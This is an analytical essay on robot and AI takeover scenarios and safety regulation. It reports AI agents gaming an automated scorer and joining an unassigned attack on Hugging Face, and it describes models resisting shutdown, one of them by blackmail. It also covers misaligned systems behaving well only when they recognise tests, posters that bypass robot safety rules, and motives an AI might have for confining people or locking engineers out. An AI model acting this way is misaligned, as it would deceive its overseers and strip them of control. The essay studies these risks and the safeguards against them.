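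Covering farmland with solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that doesn't affect machines increases in some regions. People protest, but they have little money and few votes. Some turn to violence, and the robots kill them "as pests". Most of the others starve within a few years.

The robots that kill the protesters intend to kill those particular people, so the scenario's name isn't quite accurate. But the famine would happen even without these robots. The violence is machine-initiated harm, while the starvation is closer to an enormous accident because it results from thousands of separate decisions about land. No AI system has to deceive its developers or seize anything by force.

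This means that watching for a single treacherous machine is less likely to prevent the scenario, and that the scenario depends on a long series of human mistakes. Voters would have to give robots political rights before securing their own food supply, and governments would have to let farmland disappear as people went hungry. A law reserving land for crops, passed while humans still held most of the votes, could prevent the famine.

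The dates are already unrealistic. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, humanoid robots become common from 2027 and might make up 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities. That would be about 200,000 robots in a city of ten million people, but Counterpoint Research estimated that companies shipped only a little over 22,000 worldwide in the first half of 2026. A delay of ten or twenty years wouldn't change the rest of the scenario, but it would give people more time to notice where events were heading.

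### Why a machine would confine people

Nobody is held captive in either of these scenarios. A likely reason is that confining people takes guards, food and medical care every day for as long as they live, while ignoring people who aren't in the way takes no resources. To choose confinement, an AI would need a reason to keep people alive and another reason not to leave them alone.

The earlier curfew example used one guard post for every 200 residents and two and a half robots per post. At that ratio, guarding eight billion people would take 40 million posts and 100 million robots. Timothy B. Lee expects that going from a good prototype to that many cheap, repairable machines would take 10 to 20 years. Three motives might justify the expense.

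The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" confine people to protect them. An AI might do the same if its developers taught it to prevent injuries but failed to teach it how much people value their freedom. Although few possible goals involve keeping people safe, developers are trying to produce systems that care about human welfare, so an AI is more likely to end up with a flawed version of that goal than with a random one.

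Confining people to protect them would also take more resources than confining them for any other motive, because the system would have to hold everybody for life without treating them roughly. The robots would need to restrain people gently and provide medical care, which are among the things they do worst. Captivity itself harms people through fights, illness and despair. A system that counted those harms might find that better medicine and safer cars prevented more injuries with fewer resources.

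Small cases are much easier to imagine. Suppose a care home tells a robot to prevent falls, and the robot calculates that a resident is less likely to fall if she can't leave her room, so it parks in her doorway each night. The confinement would be a human decision if the managers had ordered it, but if they would have been horrified, the robot has confined her on its own initiative. The only physical ability it needs is to block a door.

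An AI might instead need people's labour. Until it is self-sufficient, it would have a strong reason to keep technicians alive but less reason to lock them up, because somebody has to visit each mine and telephone pole, and a prisoner can't do that without a guard. Skilled workers can also sabotage equipment in ways that are hard to detect. A robot dexterous enough to guard a miner all day might be more useful doing the mining itself.

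The AI in *AI 2027* pays people well, and they work for it willingly. In another of the stories by Critch and Tsimerman, two AI systems win a war with the help of human allies, then keep the survivors content with entertainment and AI companions while secretly building enough robots to run the economy. They then use people as raw material. People have forced others to work throughout history, so an AI short of money or time might do it too. But it would have less reason to do so with each job that robots take over, and once robots can do every job, people's usefulness as workers no longer protects them.

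The remaining motive is preservation. An AI might want to study people, or keep some in case they prove useful later. It might also want hostages if another powerful AI or a surviving government cared about human lives. It would not need many people for these purposes. Guarding 10,000 people at the same ratio would take 50 posts and 125 robots, a negligible number for a system that commands millions.

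Keeping records of people could take even fewer resources than keeping them alive. The AI in *AI 2027* keeps genomes and brain scans but no living humans. However, nobody can currently revive a person from a scan, and if that remains impossible, living people would be the only complete record. Preservation is therefore the most believable motive for holding people for a long time, but it would apply to very few people and would not protect the rest.

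An AI could lock a door simply to delay engineers who were on their way to switch it off. Confining them for an hour would take almost no effort, would need no robot if the lock were electronic, and would help with almost any goal that requires the system to keep running.

### What AI agents did in 2026

The best evidence about misaligned goals comes from computer networks. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although this was not part of their assigned tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer marked their work so that they could fool it, rather than trying to steal the answers.

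A mistake in the test gave many of them impossible tasks, which they could pass only by cheating. The investigators had to use AI tools for much of the reading, and they describe these tools as often unreliable, so their account of the motive is a well-informed interpretation that later work could revise.

Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that future agents could secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company and influence the models it builds next. In her scenario, the company would hand over more and more of its work, and governments and armies would come to depend on the same systems. The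 agents could seize control by force only after that.

The incident supports two of the premises. Capable systems spent days pursuing a goal that their developers had not intended, and they crossed a boundary that they recognised. But their goal was a passing mark, which is much narrower than the permanent power that Cotra worries about, and the test would have ended whether they succeeded or failed. They had no robots, and hurting someone would not have improved their scores, so the attack is no evidence that an AI would choose physical violence. It is more relevant to whether an AI could hijack internet-connected robots.

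The closest test with a real robot is Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, in which an AI model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. The dog did not hurt or block anybody. Ten physical trials are too few to measure the rate precisely, since 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

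### Do AI systems resist being switched off?

Thorstad describes a computer experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

He pays most attention to a larger experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

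Thorstad argues that these results are weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. The models had a task to finish and, at first, no clear reason to prefer shutdown. Nothing they did could cause serious harm. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained exactly how to shut down. Much of the resistance may have come from ambiguity about which instruction to follow rather than a drive to survive.

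This is reassuring about systems that are trying to obey, but less so about a system that is hiding its goals, which would have good reason to shut down when told to during a test. The fictional AI in *AI 2027* recognises when its developers are testing it and behaves well. As systems get better at recognising tests, good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence of how they would behave if they controlled a million robots.

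### Could people defend themselves?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks *AI 2027* makes it far too easy for an AI to exterminate humanity. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he points out that the leading AI gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though people in the same scenario cure cancer and ageing by 2029. If one AI can cover the prairies with factories, he argues, the second-best AI should be able to install air filters and sensors in people's buildings.

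He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, immediate testing by three, and better immune protection by one and a half. Together that is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

If each patient would normally infect 15 others, the average would fall to 15/18, or about 0.8, and the outbreak would die out. The calculation assumes that the three measures work independently and that nearly everyone has them.

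A partial defence against the disease would leave the robots with many more people to find. In *AI 2027*, drones only have to find a few survivors in bunkers and submarines. If one person in twenty survived the disease, the drones would have to hunt down 400 million people, all of them aware of the danger and many of them armed.

Buterin thinks that a good chance of failure might stop the AI from attacking at all. Suppose it gives a successful takeover the value S, a failed attempt the value F, and continued cooperation with people the value C. If it compares averages, it will attack only when its chance of success p satisfies

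p > (C − F) / (S − F).

If an AI values a successful attack at 100 (S), a failed attack at 0 (F) and cooperation at 70 (C), attacking is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 70%. Defences that lowered that chance from 90% to 50% would make cooperation the better choice. They would deter the AI less if its developers were about to delete it, because cooperation might then be worth only 5, and it would attack even with a 10% chance of success.

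The scenario's supporters can reply that by 2030 humans have no second-best AI on their side, because the Chinese system has joined the conspiracy, and that the AI controls the governments and media that would have to order the filters. Buterin partly accepts this, agreeing that defence is unrealistic when one system gets very far ahead of all the others. His defences also require that local authorities outside the AI's control run physical security, that the AI can't hack all of them at once, and that it hasn't persuaded people they need no protection. The disagreement is mainly about whether capable rivals would remain. Buterin describes his arguments as speculative.

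### Could an AI build a robot army unnoticed?

In the comments under an article in his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee objects to the writer Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that AI systems could develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. His objection concerns factories. He imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the mental labour of a million workers, and asks what it would do next.

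An AI system would need a permit to build a large robot factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. The workers would realise they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, the AI would have to build ports and airports before starting on the factory, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make plenty of light weapons but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires.

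Other readers reply that an AI could earn money online and hire people who never learn what their work is for, or send harmful instructions through systems people already trust, such as navigation apps. Lee doubts that traffic jams and toy drones would be enough to conquer the world, and he is probably right.

Lee's objection is much weaker against *AI 2027*, which he was not responding to. In that scenario, the AI builds its factories openly while hiding its intentions. Two governments ask for the robots because each fears the other, and they waive the usual permits. The workers know they are making weapons and assume that their own country will control them. Lee's practical advice is to keep people in charge of weapons and essential infrastructure, which would block this route as well. As one reader objects, companies and armies would then have to give up much of what makes AI useful to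 them.

### Are present methods a dead end?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, doubts that today's methods will produce the kind of AI in these scenarios. He has long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence just by growing larger, because they learn mainly from text, understand the physical world poorly and are bad at planning. He also thinks the desire to dominate is a product of human evolution and doesn't come with intelligence.

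The agents that attacked Hugging Face are some evidence against part of this view. According to Cotra, their joint projects outlasted many of the individual agents, which suggests a considerable ability to plan on computers. But they are not evidence of physical skill, and the poor dexterity of today's robots fits well with LeCun's doubts about that. If he is right, the danger may still arrive later through another method, and he is trying to develop one.

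LeCun's point about dominance answers the fear of a machine that wants to rule, but the five-step argument requires only that control be useful to the AI. He believes engineers can build in objectives that keep a system obedient. The premise about misaligned goals depends on whether they can do so reliably.

### What happens when the uncertainties multiply

In this argument, disaster occurs only if all five steps happen. If each step has the same probability, the chance of all five happening is that probability raised to the fifth power.

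| Chance of each step | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

Two people who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore reach very different overall probabilities. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance gets 3% overall, while someone who gives each one 80% gets 33%. None of these figures is an estimate of the real risk.

The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. For example, the chance that people fail to switch off a misaligned system should be estimated for a highly capable system that has hidden its goals and already controls factories and robots. That chance could be much higher than it would be for a misaligned chatbot today, which people could easily switch off.

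The difference can be large. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world handles AI carefully, in which case each step has a 20% chance, and a 50% chance that it handles AI carelessly, in which case each has an 80% chance. Taken alone, every step has a probability of 50%, so careless multiplication gives 3%. The real answer is

0.5 × 0.2<sup>5</sup> + 0.5 × 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 16%.

The result is five times higher because the steps share a cause, carelessness. If the first step happens, the world is probably a careless one, so the chance of the second rises from 50% to 68%.

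A list of steps can also mislead because of how someone divides it. If a sceptic splits "people fail to stop it" into five smaller failures and gives each one 80%, the combined probability of that step falls to 33%. A supporter could make the total look larger by merging several steps into one. Adding detail to a story also makes it less likely. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but that working out a specific scenario is useful even if it is unlikely. The chance that events follow *AI 2027* in detail is close to zero, but we can infer very little from that about the chance that an AI takes over in some other way.

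Other routes have to be added. The famine that Critch and Tsimerman describe doesn't require an AI with a secret plan, so it could happen even if the five-step argument failed. If the five steps had a 3% chance and a separate route had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.97 × 0.95 = 8%.

Much less has to go wrong for smaller harms to occur. The care-home robot in the doorway could cause harm on its own, without outwitting a government or owning a factory, if its goal were badly chosen and nobody checked the corridor that night.

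## Why do safeguards against accidents not settle the larger scenarios?

Engineers designed most of today's robot safeguards to prevent accidents, reasonably assuming that a robot's owner wants nobody to get hurt and that parts fail at random. Neither assumption is safe when a hijacker, a ruler or a misaligned AI system deliberately uses the robot to do harm. For example, a fence protects a technician from a robot that cannot detect her, but not from a supervisor who locks her inside it.

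### How accident safeguards work

The oldest safeguard is a fence with a switch that stops the robot when somebody opens the gate. Where there is no fence, a scanner can watch the floor and stop the robot when a person comes too close. Suppose the person walks towards the robot at speed u, the robot moves at speed v, the system needs time r to react, and the robot then brakes steadily for time b. The scanner has to trigger the stop at a distance of at least

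d = u(r + b) + vr + vb/2.

If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake, the person covers 0.8 metres before the robot stops. The robot covers 0.1 metres while reacting and 0.2 metres while braking, so the minimum separation is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres. Engineers add a margin for outstretched arms and measurement errors.

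A robot that works within people's reach can move slowly and push gently. Halving its speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, but if it spends all day carrying things, it also delivers about half as much. Makers can also limit the force of its motors or program it to stop when it meets unexpected resistance.

An emergency stop usually cuts power to the motors. A humanoid could then fall on someone, so its emergency stop might have to lower it to the floor first.

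A fallback state is one a machine enters when it can no longer operate normally. British rules, for example, require a drone to be able to return safely to the ground if it loses contact with its pilot. The right fallback depends on the situation. Pulling over was the wrong one for the Cruise taxi, which had a woman underneath it. Vermeer and colleagues propose an order of priorities for a malfunctioning robot: avoid humans, then avoid critical infrastructure, then go to a safe place and wait for repair.

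Makers also test robots before selling them, and incident reports help them find what the tests missed. For example, Uber changed its software after its car killed Elaine Herzberg. Learning from incidents depends on injuries happening a few at a time, so that the first ones lead to changes that prevent later ones. It offers much less protection if the first serious failure affects every robot at once.

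### The rules in December 2026

The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its February 2025 edition was the first major revision since 2011. OEM Magazine (2025) reports that the new edition explicitly states how reliable safety functions must be, adds cybersecurity requirements, and includes rules for robots that share a workspace with people.

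The second part of the standard, which covers complete robot installations, does not apply to military, police, medical or household robots, or to places open to the public, according to ISO (2025). It deals with intended use and with misuse that the installer could reasonably foresee. Stepping over a low wall, as Wanda Holbrook did, can be foreseeable misuse. Criminal law, rather than the standard, deals with an owner who deliberately uses the robot to kill someone.

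Existing standards do not fully cover humanoid robots at work. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by the British trade body MTA, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that must balance. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that could become unstable without power, however many legs or wheels they have.

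The ISO safety standard for humanoid robots had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it around May 2028. Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, said that standards are not laws but customers and regulators can make them compulsory in practice.

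According to ISO, the draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it does not cover robots that a person steers entirely by remote control. A humanoid in a kitchen would instead come under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. The revised edition of that standard was still a final draft in June 2026.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Some guides still give 14 January, the date before a correction listed by the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions. Industry representatives asked for a delay until December 2027 for the duties to protect safety systems from tampering, because a supporting technical standard wasn't ready. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper on a July 2026 amendment still gives 20 January as the regulation's start date.

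Without that amendment, the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would have imposed its "high-risk" duties directly on AI that performs safety functions in machinery. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains that the European Commission must now write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead, to apply from 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, says the change should spare manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act.

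China has begun to register individual humanoids. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes a 29-character code, with 2 characters for the country, 4 for the company, 6 for the model and 17 for the individual robot. Under the scheme's rule of "no code, no market access", every humanoid sold or used in China must be registered, and makers must recall robots with common defects. Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that a repairer who replaces a key part needs authorisation and must retest the robot.

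By June 2026 the scheme had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots, but both reports describe a system that is only starting. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that on 2 December the industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard under which each robot would need a tamper-proof identifier. This suggests the earlier rule was not yet fully binding.

The ministry also asked for comments on plans for eight other mandatory standards, including ones on electrical and mechanical safety, according to an editorial in Yicai, a Chinese business newspaper. Two days earlier, the science ministry had published guidelines under which people should be able to intervene and, if necessary, pause or stop a robot. In October, China had already approved its first six national standards for humanoids, to take effect in 2027, according to Sina Finance.

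A code of this kind can help investigators identify a robot's maker and find others with the same defect, but it does not stop any of these robots from moving.

### What Perlo and colleagues find missing

Perlo and colleagues compared civilian rules in the United States, the EU and the UK with the risks of embodied AI. They found that the rules were most complete for physical harm, especially from cars and drones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, makes a company legally responsible for a car while it drives itself. No similar law exists for a robot that looks after someone at home.

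Certification is the first gap that Perlo and colleagues identify. The EU's Machinery Regulation covers many kinds of robot and forbids a machine to act "beyond its defined task and movement space". That limit is clear for a welding arm, but less clear for a household robot that might be meant to enter every room and handle almost anything. Perlo and colleagues doubt that laboratories accustomed to testing materials and locks can judge such a robot, and it is unclear which regulator should.

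Few reliable tests exist for how safely robots run by AI models behave, and no law requires makers to use such tests for all the main types of risk. These tests could check whether a robot still works properly outside the simulation it was trained in, or whether a user can persuade it to break its safety rules.

The rules for monitoring robots after sale are vague. The Machinery Regulation requires that people be able to correct a machine "at all times", but doesn't specify whether that means controlling it as it operates or sending it an update later. Perlo and colleagues also see a contradiction between the regulation, which requires makers to keep safety data for a year, and the AI Act, which requires at least six months. A maker can satisfy both by keeping the data for a year, so the larger problem is deciding what to record and who may examine it.

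The gaps are widest for economic and political effects. Perlo and colleagues found no adequate rules in any of the three places for mass job losses or the concentration of power among robot owners. They also ask whether robots should be allowed to build other robots, a question no existing policy settles. Their review leaves out military and police robots, which a ruler would be most likely to use against a population.

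### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose a warehouse robot passes close to people n times without injuring anyone. If each pass has the same independent chance p of an injury, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≈ e<sup>−pn</sup>.

When p is 3/n, the chance of a clean record is about e<sup>−3</sup>, or 5%. A higher injury rate would make a clean record less likely, so we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. The figure of 275 million miles for driverless cars comes from the same calculation.

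If a robot passes people 30,000 times without injuring anyone, its injury rate is probably below one in 10,000 passes. But 1,000 such robots, each passing people 100 times a day, would make 100,000 passes daily, so that record would still be compatible with nearly ten injuries a day.

The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Thirty thousand passes among trained warehouse staff can't establish how often the robot would injure a toddler in a kitchen. If nobody hijacked the robot during the trials, n is zero for hijacked robots, and 3/n sets no limit on how often one would injure someone.

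An attacker can also deliberately trigger a fault that would rarely occur by chance. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research laboratory for the safety of robots and other physical AI, describe trials in which researchers put text on posters and bags to get around a robot's safety rules. This worked from different distances and angles and in different light. Suppose only one poster in a million would make a robot behave dangerously. The robot might never encounter such a poster in years of ordinary use, but someone who discovered the wording could print it and hang it by the front door.

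A misaligned AI system that recognises tests, like the one in *AI 2027*, could also build up a clean safety record by behaving safely during them. Alt and colleagues expect advanced models to learn to tell simulations from real surroundings, so even a million safe trials in a simulated kitchen might not reveal how a system would behave in a real one. Tests with real robots are slower and more expensive, and testers cannot ethically stage many dangerous situations with real people.

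### Two fleets that average one injury a year

Consider two fleets of 100,000 robots. In one, each robot has its own independent chance of one in 100,000 per year of injuring someone. In the other, the robots share a flaw, and there is a chance of one in 100,000 per year that it makes every robot injure someone. The average is the same:

100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 injury a year.

| | Separate faults | Shared flaw |
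|---|---|---|
| Average injuries per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year without injuries | 37% | 99.999% |
| Chance of ten years without injuries | 0.005% | 99.99% |
| Chance of ten or more injuries in a year | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Injuries if the shared flaw takes effect | Does not apply | 100,000 |

The fleet with separate faults is so unlikely to cause mass harm that we can ignore the possibility. The fleet with the shared flaw will probably never hurt anyone, but if it does, it will injure 100,000 people. After ten years, a regulator who compared accident records would probably find about ten injuries in the fleet with separate faults and none in the other, so the more dangerous fleet would look safer.

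Adding robots to a fleet provides little evidence about failures that would affect all of them at once. If 100,000 robots run for ten years without an injury, they provide a million robot-years of evidence about separate faults, which by the 3/n rule puts the rate of such faults below about three in a million per robot per year. But a flaw in shared software could affect every robot at once, so the fleet provides only ten years of evidence about that kind of flaw. By the same rule, the chance of a fleet-wide failure could still be as high as 30% a year. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 a year would take 300,000 years without a failure.

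Regulators therefore need evidence other than accident records. They can examine how a company sends out updates and pay experts to try to break into its systems. This work finds specific weaknesses, but it can't produce a trustworthy probability such as one in 100,000 (a made-up example).

A company can also make linked failures smaller. If it sends each update to 1% of the fleet first and waits a day, a fault that appears within that day affects 1,000 robots instead of 100,000. An attacker could get around this by programming the robots to behave normally until a chosen date after the full rollout.

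### What RAND proposes, and what it would cost

Vermeer and colleagues propose that makers design robots to fail safely and then secure them against tampering and hacking. Governments would use liability, standards and bans to make sure makers do this.

The most specific security proposal is to let robots receive software updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station. Nobody could then take over a moving robot by sending it a false update. Updates would reach a humanoid that charges several times a day with little delay, but would take much longer to reach a machine that sits unused in a shed. The rule would not help if the attacker controlled the server that sends updates to the charging stations.

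Vermeer and colleagues would also ban wireless reception except from authorised sources and require a secure channel through which people can direct a robot or shut it down. The channel matters because a large fleet is hard to stop by hand. If 1,000 technicians could each visit ten robots a day, they would need ten days to switch off 100,000. But anyone who stole the channel's keys could also send commands to the whole fleet. A channel that accepted only the command to stop would limit the damage, although a thief could still stop robots to block roads or halt deliveries.

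They also recommend specialised robots, because a hijacked vacuum cleaner is less dangerous than a hijacked humanoid. A maker would add an arm, a sensor or a powerful computer only if the job required it, and regulators would ask it to justify anything extra. But a family might then need separate machines for the dishes, the laundry and the garden. Companies are developing general-purpose robots because one machine could do all of these jobs.

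The strictest proposals are bans. Vermeer and colleagues suggest prohibiting weapons on civilian robots, which would cost the economy little. They also suggest keeping AGI out of the software that controls mobile robots and using narrower AI for navigation and set tasks. They are most concerned about robots that combine high mobility, skilful hands and enough computing power to run AGI, which might need to be banned from some sensitive places and carefully regulated elsewhere. But the same combination would make robots most useful, and Vermeer and colleagues concede that few, if any, broad restrictions would have no economic cost.

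Bans are also hard to enforce. A maker could follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, for instance by selling a robot's hands separately. Inspectors would struggle to check millions of robots, and a country that refused to join the ban could gain a commercial advantage.

| Safeguard | Accidental harm | Human-directed harm | Machine-initiated harm | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
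| Fences and distance | Strong while people stay outside | Helps against hijackers, but an owner can remove the fence or lock someone in | Helps if the AI can't open the gate | Space, and no work side by side |
| Speed and force limits | Strong | Helps if the limits are in the hardware | Helps if the AI can't alter the hardware | Slower work |
| Emergency stops and fallback states | Strong if stopping is safe | Helps people who can reach the controls | Weak if the AI can block or disable them | Interruptions, extra equipment |
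| Testing and incident reports | Strong for common faults | Weak, because attackers look for what the tests missed | Weak if the AI recognises tests | Delays before sale |
| Secure design and updates | Limits the spread of faulty updates | Strong against hijackers, useless against the owner | Makes it harder for an AI to take over other robots | Security staff, slower updates |
| Specialised robots | Fewer ways to go wrong | Gives a hijacker fewer abilities to use | Gives an AI fewer abilities to use | Several machines in place of one |
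| Banned combinations of capabilities | Small effect | Helps against hijackers, but armies may be exempt | Could be strong if every country enforced it | Loss of some of the most useful robots |

Hardware limits have an advantage over software limits because a remote attacker can't change a motor. But a person standing next to the robot can change it, and another robot might be able to as well. Alt and colleagues warn that advanced systems with hands could remove their own physical guards. No current humanoid is known to have done this, and it would be difficult with today's clumsy robotic hands.

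These measures do little against a government that turns its own robots on the population, because it owns the robots, holds the security keys and can exempt itself from the bans. Vermeer and colleagues would ban civilians from owning weaponised robots but allow armies to have them, and ISO 10218-2 excludes military and police uses. Protection against such a government depends more on courts, legislatures and people who refuse to cooperate.

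### Does speculative harm draw effort away from present harm?

In March 2023, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They argued that the letter focused on imagined future dangers and ignored harm that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. A similar objection applies to robots. Most of the American deaths that Layne counted happened during maintenance, and better locks and shutdown procedures could prevent such deaths now. Experts and officials have limited time, so working on robot armies leaves them less time to improve these safeguards.

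Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake, leaving no record of why. The article objects that the EU's July 2026 amendment leaves workers without AI-specific safeguards for such machines until 2028.

The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't show that speculation is to blame. Lawmakers made the change to simplify the rules for industry and avoid duplication, not to free up time to work on catastrophic risks. The AI Act's duties for other products with AI safety components also start in August 2028, so much of the delay comes from a general postponement.

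Alt and colleagues argue for separate work on the larger risks. They say existing standards cover only immediate harm on impact and would not apply to a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. This claim is somewhat overstated, since the EU regulation also deals with people becoming trapped inside machines. But their broader point is sound, because measures against collisions don't address hijacked fleets or the concentration of power. They also expect international competition to encourage companies and governments to use unsafe robots before solutions exist.

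Vermeer and colleagues add that acting early is cheaper, because designs and standards are easier to change before millions of robots are in use. A sceptic can answer that rules written for machines that don't yet exist may fit the real ones badly. Alt and colleagues, who have an interest in more funding for their field, admit that its researchers don't yet know all the questions they should ask.

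In experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about AI destroying humanity made readers more worried about that possibility, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This suggests that public concern about one risk need not reduce concern about another. The experiments did not measure budgets or legislators' time, which are much more clearly limited.

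The disagreement is also about how to use very uncertain numbers. If the fleet with the shared flaw has a one in 100,000 chance of failing each year, preventing that failure saves as many people on average as preventing all the injuries in the other fleet. It may even deserve priority, because hospitals can treat one injured person a year but not 100,000 in a day. But accident records can't show whether the chance is that high or only one in ten million. At the lower figure, the average falls to one injury in a hundred years, and better locks would save far more people.

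Some measures are justified under either figure. Secure updates protect a factory from ordinary criminals as well as from an attacker with AGI, and a reliable log would help investigators after a forklift brake failure or a hijacking. A ban on robots with skilful hands and powerful onboard AI is much harder to justify by present injuries, because the Ohio workers who cut their hands or strained their backs were hurt around ordinary industrial machines, which the ban would not cover.
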